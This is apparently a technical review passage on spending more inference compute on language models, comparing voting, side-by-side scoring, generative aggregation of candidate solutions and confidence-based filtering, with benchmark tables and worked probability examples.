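They also penalized faulty programs. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and returning nothing earned zero. If a wrong program loses four points, returning a program is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Later attempts meet this threshold less often, because the model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining tasks it is more likely to pass with a faulty program.

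When each error carried a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this test, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For some models the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly than for others, which allowed many more attempts when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain the difference. They used short exercises with tests written by people, but a deployed system may have to rely on model-written tests, and these can also reject correct programs.

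### Rating candidates side by side

A language model can also rate its own solutions, without a trained scorer or tests. But when it rates each one in a separate call, an 8 in one call may not mean the same as an 8 in another. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model rates two solutions in the same call, each from 1 to 10. A solution's final score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with more weight on wins by a wide margin.

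Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 calls. Singh and colleagues use between 16 and 48 calls, organised like a Swiss-system chess tournament. The first comparisons give every candidate some opponents, and later ones pair candidates with similar scores. On programming and mathematics benchmarks, this method improved accuracy by up to 10% over rating each candidate separately.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, investigated why such methods still fall short of coverage. A perfect selector would turn every gain in coverage into an equal gain in accuracy, and the possible gains are large even for frontier models. On Terminal-Bench 4, where AI agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, making five attempts instead of one raises coverage by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's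 Fable 5.1.

The tournament method could not do this with GPT-OSS-20B. As N rose from 8 to 128 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, delivered accuracy improved modestly, but the gap between it and coverage grew from about 5 points to 11. On problems from HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, the gap grew from about 6 points to 11.

Buvanesh and colleagues propose a simpler method, SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four and has the model rate all four in one call. It then repeats this with new random groups and returns the candidate with the highest average rating. One round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls instead of the 128 needed to rate them separately.

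The researchers compared the methods with 128 candidates per question, using GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's highest accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the best rival method, and it matched the rival's highest accuracy at 17% to 41% lower total cost. On programming, all the methods reached similar accuracy, although SCORPIO reached it at 18% lower cost with GPT-OSS-20B. They averaged results over 20 runs, but the HMMT set has only 30 problems, so even a 7-point gain there would amount to about two problems.

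Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. A gap also remained with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage with eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model compared summaries of the attempts, which may have left out details it needed.

### What more scoring can and cannot repair

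To explain the gap, Buvanesh and colleagues look at every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect candidate. If the incorrect one scores at least as high, the pair counts as a ranking error. Let p be the probability of this error when the whole scoring procedure is rerun. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the model always ranks a pair wrongly, p = 1 and all of the error is bias. If it ranks the pair wrongly half the time, the squared bias and the variance are equal.

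Averaging more ratings brings each candidate's score closer to its long-run average. As a result, p falls towards 0 if the correct candidate has the higher long-run average and rises towards 1 if the incorrect one does. Additional scoring therefore resembles additional voting, because it settles on the candidate with the highest long-run average, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that after one round the model misranks 90% of pairs with probability 0.3 and the other 10% with probability 0.7. If the differences in ratings are normally distributed, the averages over all pairs change as follows, in percent.

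| Scoring rounds | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The measured results were similar, with bias falling at first and then levelling off while variance kept falling. Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, variance dropped by 19–28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. The researchers estimate that this share would be 91–99% with unlimited rounds, although the estimate relies on extending a fitted curve.

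The choice of opponents affects bias and variance differently. The tournament pairs candidates with similar scores, which are harder to compare, so its rankings are less repeatable. Random pairs reduced variance faster than the tournament did, even when the researchers limited SCORPIO to two candidates per call. But the tournament had lower bias on the programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B, so its harder comparisons may sometimes reveal errors that random ones miss.

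### How many candidates to rate in one call

One HMMT problem shows how rating responses together can reduce bias. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 responses, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so a vote would choose the wrong answer. One response wrongly assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. It received a 10 in 19 of 20 ratings when rated alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings when rated in random groups of four. In one of these group ratings, the model identified the conflicting answers, checked the assumption and found that it was wrong.

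A group can provide this contrast only if it contains a correct response. On this problem, 35% of random pairs that contain a given incorrect candidate also contain a correct response, and 73% of such groups of four contain at least one. If only one of the 128 responses were correct, only 2.4% of such groups of four would contain the correct response. Rating candidates together may therefore help least on problems where coverage depends on a single correct response.

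Buvanesh and colleagues compared group sizes of one, two, four and eight. Rating candidates one at a time produced the most bias. Larger groups reduced variance faster for the same money because each round took fewer calls, so the budget allowed more rounds. But on the programming problems, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups for both models. The researchers suggest that comparing eight programs in one call may be harder. If so, the model could repeat the same mistakes, and extra rounds would not correct them. The researchers chose groups of four as a compromise.

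Changing the judge reduced bias more than adding rounds did. When Qwen3.5-4B chose among its own responses, it was right on 67.6% of the HMMT problems and 57.0% of the programming problems. When GPT-OSS-20B rated the same responses, accuracy rose to 75.0% and 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, so these results don't show that using a different model as the judge helps in itself. A fair test of GPT-OSS-20B's value as a judge would also compare the cost with that of having it write the answers.

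Some evidence suggests that judges of similar quality make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same bias on the programming problems but disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Each was right on roughly half of those, so combining their ratings might correct some of their errors.

### Scoring during search and aggregation

A system can also use scores to decide which unfinished responses to continue. Buvanesh and colleagues had SCORPIO rate unfinished solutions after every 2,048 tokens and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter each time, for up to four rounds. On the programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B, this was 10 points more accurate than the best competing search method. On AIME 2024, where single responses were already very accurate, it did about as well as a method that uses the model's token probabilities and takes less compute. Rating each unfinished solution three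 times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the models and benchmarks.

Better scoring also changed the effect of N on recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines small groups of candidates into a new pool. Singh and colleagues had already found that the pool's coverage falls from round to round, as the model discards or spoils correct candidates. Buvanesh and colleagues found that larger pools could also make the final answers worse. With GPT-OSS-20B on the programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 candidates to 128 lowered accuracy by 6 points and used about 16 times as much computation.

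They traced part of the decline on one problem to responses that tried to use an unavailable software tool instead of writing the complete program the task called for. In a pool of 128, the share of these responses grew from 5.8% at the start to 40% after ten rounds. At the starting rate, about 62% of pools of eight would contain no such response, while almost every pool of 128 would contain several. A larger pool is therefore more likely to include a rare mistake, which may then spread.

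When SCORPIO rated the responses in the pool after each round and kept only the better half, these failed responses almost disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. With this filtering, larger pools improved the final answers across the programming benchmark instead of making them worse.

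## Experiments in which a model reads the candidates and writes the answer

A model that combines candidates into a new answer has to read them together. This limits K to the number of candidates that fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and, in practice, to the number it can still compare accurately. Voting and scoring don't have this limit, because a program can count the votes of 10,000 candidates and a scorer can rate them a few at a time.

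Reading the candidates also changes which mistakes are possible. If only one of eight candidates is right, a vote can return the right answer only through a tie-break, while a model that reads all eight may recognize that only that candidate's reasoning has no errors. But the model may also reject a correct majority or adopt a wrong answer that it would not have reached alone. The model's answer is also randomly sampled, so two runs on the same candidates can give different answers.

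### Choosing the most consistent response

In an early method, the model chose one of the candidates instead of writing a new answer. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the candidates into one prompt and asked the model which was most consistent with the others. This extends voting to summaries and other free-form answers. With eight candidates from PaLM 2-L or GPT-3.5, the method scored within 0.7 points of choosing the most common final answer on two sets of mathematics problems.

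With more candidates, accuracy kept rising on database queries and TruthfulQA, but summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five candidates, and accuracy on GSM8K fell at 16. The model also chose the most common answer less often with 16 candidates than with eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggled with the longer prompt and could not count reliably. Shuffling the candidates made little difference.

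Later work identified other weaknesses. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) notes that the combined prompt is new text, so the system cannot reuse the key-value states it computed while writing the candidates. In two examples from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model compared mathematics solutions step by step but immediately gave a verdict on computer programs.

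### Training a model to combine solutions

A model may need specific training to write a good answer from several drafts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Drafts to Answers*, had a 72-billion-parameter model combine the drafts for each of 64,000 requests into a reference answer. They then trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to produce that answer from the request and the drafts, a method they call aggregation fine-tuning. On GSM8K and a test of instruction following, these models improved further when they combined their own drafts, while models with ordinary fine-tuning did not.

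Using more drafts improved the results, as did adding rounds of combining. To compare the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues sampled ten drafts for each of 100 requests and had the model combine every possible group of five, 25,200 groups in all. Better drafts improved the result more than varied ones did. But the same reward model rated both the drafts and the results, so its biases could exaggerate the link between draft quality and result quality.

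In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, which needs no reference solutions to imitate. They trained their aggregator, AggLM, from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and divided each problem's solutions into groups of eight. AggLM read a group, wrote a solution and received a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

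Accuracy depended on which groups of candidate answers were used for training. In most groups the most common answer was already correct, so a model trained on all of them could earn rewards by following the majority. Training only on groups with a wrong majority made rewards rare. Both approaches improved only slightly on the untrained model's 44.9% on AIME 2025. Training on all groups gave 46.7%, and training only on those with a wrong majority gave 46.1%. Using every group with a wrong majority, plus half as many with a correct one, gave 50.0%.

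The table shows accuracy in percent when each method combined eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Plurality vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
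| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Coverage | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

AggLM beat the vote by 3 to 5 points on all four tests, but each test has only 30 problems, so the gains total about five problems out of 120. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 groups per problem and four answers per group, which reduces the noise from randomness in the models' answers but not the noise from having so few problems. Training the solution-writing model on AggLM's training problems raised its AIME 2025 accuracy by only 1.5 points, so practice on those problems does not explain AggLM's gain.

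AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the candidates disagreed most. When most of the eight candidates gave the same answer, the two methods performed about equally well. AggLM was trained on eight candidates at a time, but its accuracy kept improving when it read more, and rose more steeply than voting's. The untrained model's accuracy rose much less with more candidates and was often lower than voting's.

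On AIME 2025, each solution took about 10,600 tokens to write and each aggregation about 3,200. Eight solutions and one aggregation take about 88,000 tokens. A vote over 16 solutions takes about 170,000 and scored lower on three of the four tests. These totals leave out the cost of reading. AggLM's prompts contain only the final write-up of each solution, not the reasoning before it, and were limited to 16,384 tokens in training. If input tokens are priced at a fifth of output tokens, a prompt of that length adds the equivalent of about 3,300 written tokens. The whole procedure then costs about as much as generating 8.6 solutions, so the eight-way vote in the table is close to an equal-cost comparison.

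That calculation excludes training, for which Zhao and colleagues sampled about five million solutions. Most of that sampling was probably unnecessary, since accuracy on AIME 2025 was 49.7% with two groups per problem instead of 16.

AggLM could also combine solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Given eight of them, it beat the vote by about one point on each AIME test and by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the two HMMT tests. A system could therefore use a small, cheap model to combine a larger model's solutions.

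When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its solutions without extended reasoning, single responses solved 11.8% of AIME 2024, the vote 18.1% and AggLM 30.0%. With extended reasoning, a single response from Qwen3-1.7B solves 50.9%. So although AggLM also reasons before it answers, it did worse when given eight of the weak solutions than the model it was trained from does alone. AggLM also fell short of a single extended-reasoning response on the other three tests.

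### Comparing aggregation with a fresh attempt

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, AggLM read eight wrong solutions to a geometry problem and found the correct answer, 510. It may have combined sound steps from the flawed solutions or solved the problem again. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) measured what the candidates contribute by giving the same model a second attempt without them.

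The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the problems came from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets of four candidates and grouped the sets by how many candidates were correct. The aggregator read the problem and the four candidates, while the fresh solve was given only the problem, with the same settings and output limit. Accuracy is in percent.

| Correct candidates in the set | Aggregator | Fresh solve | Plurality vote |
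|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

The fresh solve does better in the lower rows of the table because easier problems produce more correct candidates. When every candidate was wrong, the aggregator still found the correct answer 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without reading them. With at least two correct candidates, reading them helped greatly. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, the first only narrowly. The 24-point gain with one correct candidate did not, because the better method varied too much from problem to problem.

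Voting was the most accurate method when at least two candidates were correct, and it needed no further model call. Its 7-point lead over the aggregator could be due to chance, since it did better on ten problems and worse on four. The aggregator's clearest advantage over voting is on sets with a single correct candidate, where the correct answer can at best tie for the most votes. If every set contained a correct candidate and these rates held, the aggregator would be more accurate overall once about one set in eight had only one correct candidate.

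It is less clear why wrong candidates lower accuracy, but the model may copy them. In a separate test, Farmanfarmaian swapped the final answers shown with the candidates for different wrong answers, and the model became 6.8 points more likely to return one of the replacements. But hiding the final answers did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they also appeared earlier in the candidates' working.

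The loss of accuracy seems to depend little on whether the candidates address the right problem. In the same run, accuracy was 29.1% when the model solved the problem afresh, 17.3% when it read wrong solutions to that problem, and 12.7% when it read four solutions of similar length to different problems. More than half of the wrong answers it gave after reading the unrelated solutions matched an answer in one of those solutions.

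On sets where every candidate was wrong, the model also wrote less as an aggregator, about 1,700 tokens compared with 8,300 when solving the problem from scratch. It may have judged the candidates instead of working through the problem. The aggregator's call cost about a third less than solving from scratch, even counting its 18,700 input tokens at a fifth of the output price. The call was also four times as fast in a smaller timing test.

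More wrong candidates hurt the aggregator more. On AIME 2025, its accuracy on all-wrong sets was 25.0% with two candidates, 22.2% with four and 3.7% with eight. Part of this fall is due to harder problems, since only problems with eight wrong candidates could enter the last group. The fresh solve's accuracy also fell, from about 42% to 35% and then 23%. But the aggregator's accuracy was about 60% of the fresh solve's with two or four candidates and only 16% of it with eight.

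A model can still combine information from different candidates, at least on problems built to require it. Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each found only in a different wrong candidate. The aggregator solved 77% of these, while fresh attempts without the candidates solved none. On the competition problems, however, seeing the candidates' working may add little when several candidates are correct. When the program scored the last answer in each response instead of the first, a model that saw only the four final answers did as well as one that also saw the solutions.

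The experiment covers one 4-billion-parameter model and 60 problems, and the all-wrong result comes from only about 20 of them. Farmanfarmaian cut each candidate off at its first answer and did not train the model to aggregate. Farmanfarmaian also built the sets to contain chosen numbers of correct candidates, so the study does not show how often each case arises in deployment, where the number of correct candidates would be unknown.

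### Aggregating in rounds

Recursive self-aggregation, the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, gets around the limit on K by working in rounds:

1. Sample N candidates to form a pool.
2. Draw K candidates at random from the pool, and have the model read them and write an improved solution.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random groups until there are N new solutions, which replace the old pool.
4. Continue until the system has produced T pools, including the first, and return a random member of the last one.

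Each solution in the second pool can draw on K of the original candidates, and each solution in the third can draw on up to K². With K = 4, a solution can therefore use ideas from all 16 original candidates after two rounds of aggregation, although the model reads at most four solutions per call.

The main tests used the same 4-billion-parameter model as Farmanfarmaian's, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. These settings produce 160 responses per question, so the researchers compared the method with a vote over 160 responses. Refinement here means repeatedly revising a single solution. Accuracy is in percent.

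| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Puzzle games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 41.9 |
| Refinement | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| One aggregation of four | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 65.2 | 45.9 |
| Vote over 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 47.4 |

The largest gain over voting, on HMMT, amounts to about four problems out of 30. Voting does not work on LiveCodeBench because two programs are rarely identical. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, voting scored 0.8 points higher. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, but the difference is only eight questions in a sample of 1,000, from a single run.

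The method costs more than a vote over the same number of responses, because the model must read four candidates before writing each of the 144 responses after the first pool. If all responses were equally long and input cost a fifth as much as output, the reading would cost as much as writing 115 more responses, making the method about 70% more expensive than the vote. The true difference may be smaller, because in Farmanfarmaian's tests the same model wrote much shorter answers when it aggregated. The ten stages must also run one after another, while a vote can sample all its responses at once. Spending the extra money on a larger vote would probably not close the accuracy gap, because the vote's answer to most questions has already settled by 160 responses.

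#### The effects of K, N and T

With 16 candidates in the pool, the largest improvement came from increasing K from 1 to 2. Increasing it beyond 3 helped little on most tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the model cannot attend well to very long prompts, so they kept K at 4.

Random selection may explain part of the pattern. Suppose only one of the 16 candidates is correct. The chance that none of the next 16 groups of K candidates contains it is (1 − K/16)^16, which is 36% for K = 1, 12% for K = 2, 4% for K = 3 and 1% for K = 4. Raising K from 1 to 2 removes most of the risk of losing the correct candidate by chance, and raising it beyond 3 reduces that risk very little.

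By the same reasoning, a larger pool takes longer to improve. Each candidate appears in K of the new groups on average, whatever the pool size. If K = 4 and the model recovers the correct answer from two thirds of the groups that contain it, one correct candidate becomes about 2.7 in the next round. That is 17% of a pool of 16 but only 8% of a pool of 32.

The measurements are consistent with this. A larger N gave higher initial coverage and higher eventual accuracy, but the gap between accuracy and coverage took more rounds to close. After ten rounds, accuracy on every task rose as N first increased from 4, but it fell slightly at the largest values of N on AIME 2025 and the puzzle games. The researchers recommend a smaller pool if time allows only a few rounds and K cannot grow. Scoring and filtering the pool between rounds, as in the previous section, is another remedy.

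Accuracy rose with additional rounds on nearly all tasks. The exception was a set of pattern-recognition puzzles, where it declined after five.

#### A stronger model and a training mismatch

Venkatraman and colleagues also used the method with Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, the score rose from 37.8% to 59.3%. This was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a system that uses much more computation for each answer, and the method cost about a tenth as much as Deep Think. However, it still needs many times as many tokens per puzzle as a single response from Flash.

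Reinforcement learning that trains a model only to answer problems directly can make it worse at combining answers. The researchers trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model this way, and another on an equal mix of direct problems and problems with four candidate solutions. With recursive self-aggregation, the first copy did worse than the original model on four of five benchmarks. The second did better than the first on all five, and better than the original on all but AIME 2025.

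### Initial coverage as a limit

If aggregation mostly spreads correct solutions through the pool, a pool with no correct solutions should stay wrong. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested repeated aggregation on two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The accuracy of single answers rose over several rounds but never exceeded the coverage of four initial responses.

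They also raised the temperature of the first responses from 0.6 to 1.0. Single-response accuracy stayed at about 66%, coverage rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, and accuracy after aggregation rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. These increases fit the idea that coverage matters, but they are only about one point on three small mathematics competitions.

This led to a training method called ParaGator. Its reward for writing candidates depends on whether at least one in a group is correct, which encourages variety, while its reward for aggregating them depends on whether the final answer is correct. The table shows results, in percent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier training to follow instructions.

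| Training | Single response | Coverage, four responses | After one aggregation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Direct answers only | 24.9 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Aggregation only | 19.7 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| ParaGator | 26.2 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

Without training, each round of aggregation made the answers worse, so repeating it can amplify a model's mistakes as well as its successes. ParaGator had the best average result after three rounds.

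The table also shows that a model can exceed its initial coverage. The model trained only to aggregate reached 31.5% after three rounds, although four of its initial responses covered just 27.4%. It exceeded four-response coverage on all four benchmarks. One possible reason is that the pool held more than four responses, so in later rounds the model could use correct ones that a sample of four would miss. Training may also have made the model better at solving problems when given the aggregation prompt than when given the problem alone. Sorting the results by whether the whole initial pool contained a correct answer would show how often the model produced one when the pool had none. A fresh-solve control would not fully separate the two explanations.

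Larger models can benefit from aggregation without special training. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a single round with Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger open model from Moonshot AI, beat both single responses and voting on four mathematics benchmarks.

### Combining long agent runs

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, and the record of one run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Eight records that long do not fit into one prompt. The final answers alone would fit, but they leave out most of the evidence.

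In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave the aggregator tools for looking things up in the records of the runs. Their system, AggAgent, can retrieve the final answers, search a run for keywords and read a chosen range of steps. It typically compares the answers first, then checks the points on which they disagree and writes its own answer. Everything it reads has to fit in one context window, however many runs there are.

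The researchers tested it with three open models, running each model eight times per task and using the same model to combine its own runs. Four benchmarks required agents to find specific facts or sets of answers, and two required them to write long reports. The table shows average scores.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
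| Plurality vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Most confident run | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Aggregator reads final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| Aggregator reads a summary of each run | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The vote's averages understate its value, because the researchers used the single-run score on the three benchmarks where votes cannot be counted.

AggAgent's advantage varied by benchmark. With GLM-4.7-Flash, about two thirds of its lead over reading the final answers came from the two report-writing benchmarks. On HealthBench-Hard, which scores answers to difficult medical questions, AggAgent scored 28.0, compared with 15.7 for reading the final answers and 8.7 for a single run. Reading summaries scored 7.4, probably because the summaries had lost details that earn points. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, AggAgent led by less than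 3 points, or four questions out of 150.

Lee and colleagues also had AggAgent choose one run and return its answer unchanged. This was competitive on the fact-finding tasks, where a run is usually either right or wrong. It did much worse on reports, because different runs contained different useful parts.

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 3.7% for reading the final answers and 41% for summarising every run first. A ninth run would have added 12.5%, more than twice as much as AggAgent. In Farmanfarmaian's mathematics experiments, by contrast, a new attempt cost only about 1.5 times as much as an aggregation, which makes it a more serious alternative.

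A stronger aggregator raised accuracy further. When MiniMax-M2.5 combined eight runs of GLM-4.7-Flash, its accuracy on one version of BrowseComp exceeded the coverage of those runs. It could not repeat the research because it had no web search while aggregating. It may have combined partial findings from several runs, or some answers may have come from its training.

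## Experiments that discard candidates before the final step

Wrong candidates can mislead a model that reads them, and they can outnumber the right answer in a vote. A system can try to prevent both by discarding the weakest candidates first. Discarding a finished candidate saves none of the tokens used to generate it, and only changes the vote or shortens what a generative aggregator has to read. Stopping a candidate partway saves the tokens not yet generated, but the system then has to judge the candidate before it contains an answer.

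Stopping responses early can save many tokens because wrong responses tend to be long. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled 115,200 responses to competition mathematics problems from six open reasoning models. Correct responses averaged about 5,600 tokens, incorrect ones 16,100, and those that never reached an answer 31,300. Part of the difference arises because hard problems produce both longer responses and more errors. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller relative gap on a single AIME 2025 problem, where correct responses averaged 35,300 tokens and incorrect ones 42,500.

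### Confidence from token probabilities

Filter-Vote, described earlier, has a model judge each candidate. DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, instead uses probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. For each token, it takes the k most probable options and calculates

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln P(j), with j running from 1 to k

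A higher value means a more certain prediction. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other options have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

DeepConf then combines thousands of these values into one score per candidate. A plain average can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried the average over the last 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence, and the lowest average over any window of 2,048 tokens. They kept the top 10% or 90% of candidates and held a vote weighted by confidence.

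The offline version generates every candidate in full before filtering. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per problem, drew 512 of them for each trial and averaged the results over 64 trials. The table shows accuracy in percent, using tail confidence. DeepSeek-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote over 512 | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
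|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

Weighting the votes without discarding any raised the average by only 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from the 10% filter. That filter helped in 16 of the 23 combinations and hurt in six. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a stricter filter hurt accuracy more. When they ranked candidates by their least confident window, accuracy was 82.7% with 90% of them kept, 79.5% with half and 77.9% with a tenth.

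The same filter helped DeepSeek-8B and hurt Qwen3-8B on the same 30 problems, so a team would need to test settings on questions with known answers to choose one for its own model. Keeping 90% of the responses is safer but changes the results little.

### Purer votes, but fewer of them

Keeping 10% of candidates leaves about 51 votes from a pool of 512 but only about 13 from a pool of 128. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) tested the smaller pool in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, sampling 128 responses per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They evaluated each method on 300 questions per benchmark. The MMLU results cover only its science and mathematics subjects, and the filters use tail confidence. Accuracy is in percent.

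| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 128 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Keep top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Keep top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Learned weights, nothing discarded | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

Keeping 90% of the candidates changed the number of correct answers by at most one per benchmark. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, including by 7 points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of remaining votes and caution that it does not contradict DeepConf's gains with 512 candidates. Their own method, which trains a small network to turn each candidate's sequence of confidence values into a voting weight, added at most about two correct answers.

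This example shows when filtering improves a vote despite leaving fewer candidates. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 55% of the candidates are correct. A filter keeps a tenth of all candidates and raises the share that are correct. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the vote selects the correct answer.

| Correct share of the votes | 13 kept from 128 | 51 kept from 512 |
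|---|---|---|
| 55% (no better than a random choice) | 64.4 | 76.4 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 92.6 |
| 65% | 87.1 | 98.6 |
| 70% | 93.8 | 99.9 |
| No filter, all votes at 55% | 87.1 | 98.8 |

Raising the correct share from 55% to 60% does not make up for the lost votes, even though the filter removes a larger share of the wrong candidates than of the right ones. The break-even point is about 65% for both pool sizes. The reliability of a vote depends roughly on the margin multiplied by the square root of the number of votes, so keeping a fraction f of the candidates improves the vote only if the margin grows by a factor of more than 1/√f. That factor is 3.2 when a tenth are kept, which here means raising the margin from 10 points to about 32, but only 1.05 when 90% are kept.

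Filtering can help far more when a wrong answer leads. If only 45% of the candidates are correct, a plain vote over 128 is right 13% of the time. A filter that raises the share to 55% makes the vote right 64% of the time with 13 votes left and 76% with 51. DeepConf's largest gains probably come from such questions, because a vote over 512 candidates already picks the correct answer when it has a clear lead. The 14-point gain on HMMT amounts to about four problems out of 30. When a model is confidently wrong, the filter instead turns a correct lead into a wrong one.

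The number of votes may not fully explain the loss on MMLU. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, 32 responses would have left about three votes after the 10% filter. Accuracy was still 87.9%, compared with 84.8% for a plain vote over 512. The small model's confidence may also be a poor guide to correctness on multiple-choice questions. On ReClor, another multiple-choice benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that confidence distinguished correct from incorrect responses only slightly better than chance. Keeping 13 candidates at random would show how much of the loss comes from the number of votes alone.

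Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results. Figures in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) imply that DeepConf's 10% filter beat plain voting by an average of 3.7 points. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) used 160 votes and chose the share to keep using separate questions. Filtering added only about half a point for three groups of candidates and nothing for a fourth, whose errors were the most alike. On web-browsing tasks with ten candidates, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% for voting. It also notes that DeepConf needs token probabilities, which limits its use with models available only through a provider's interface.

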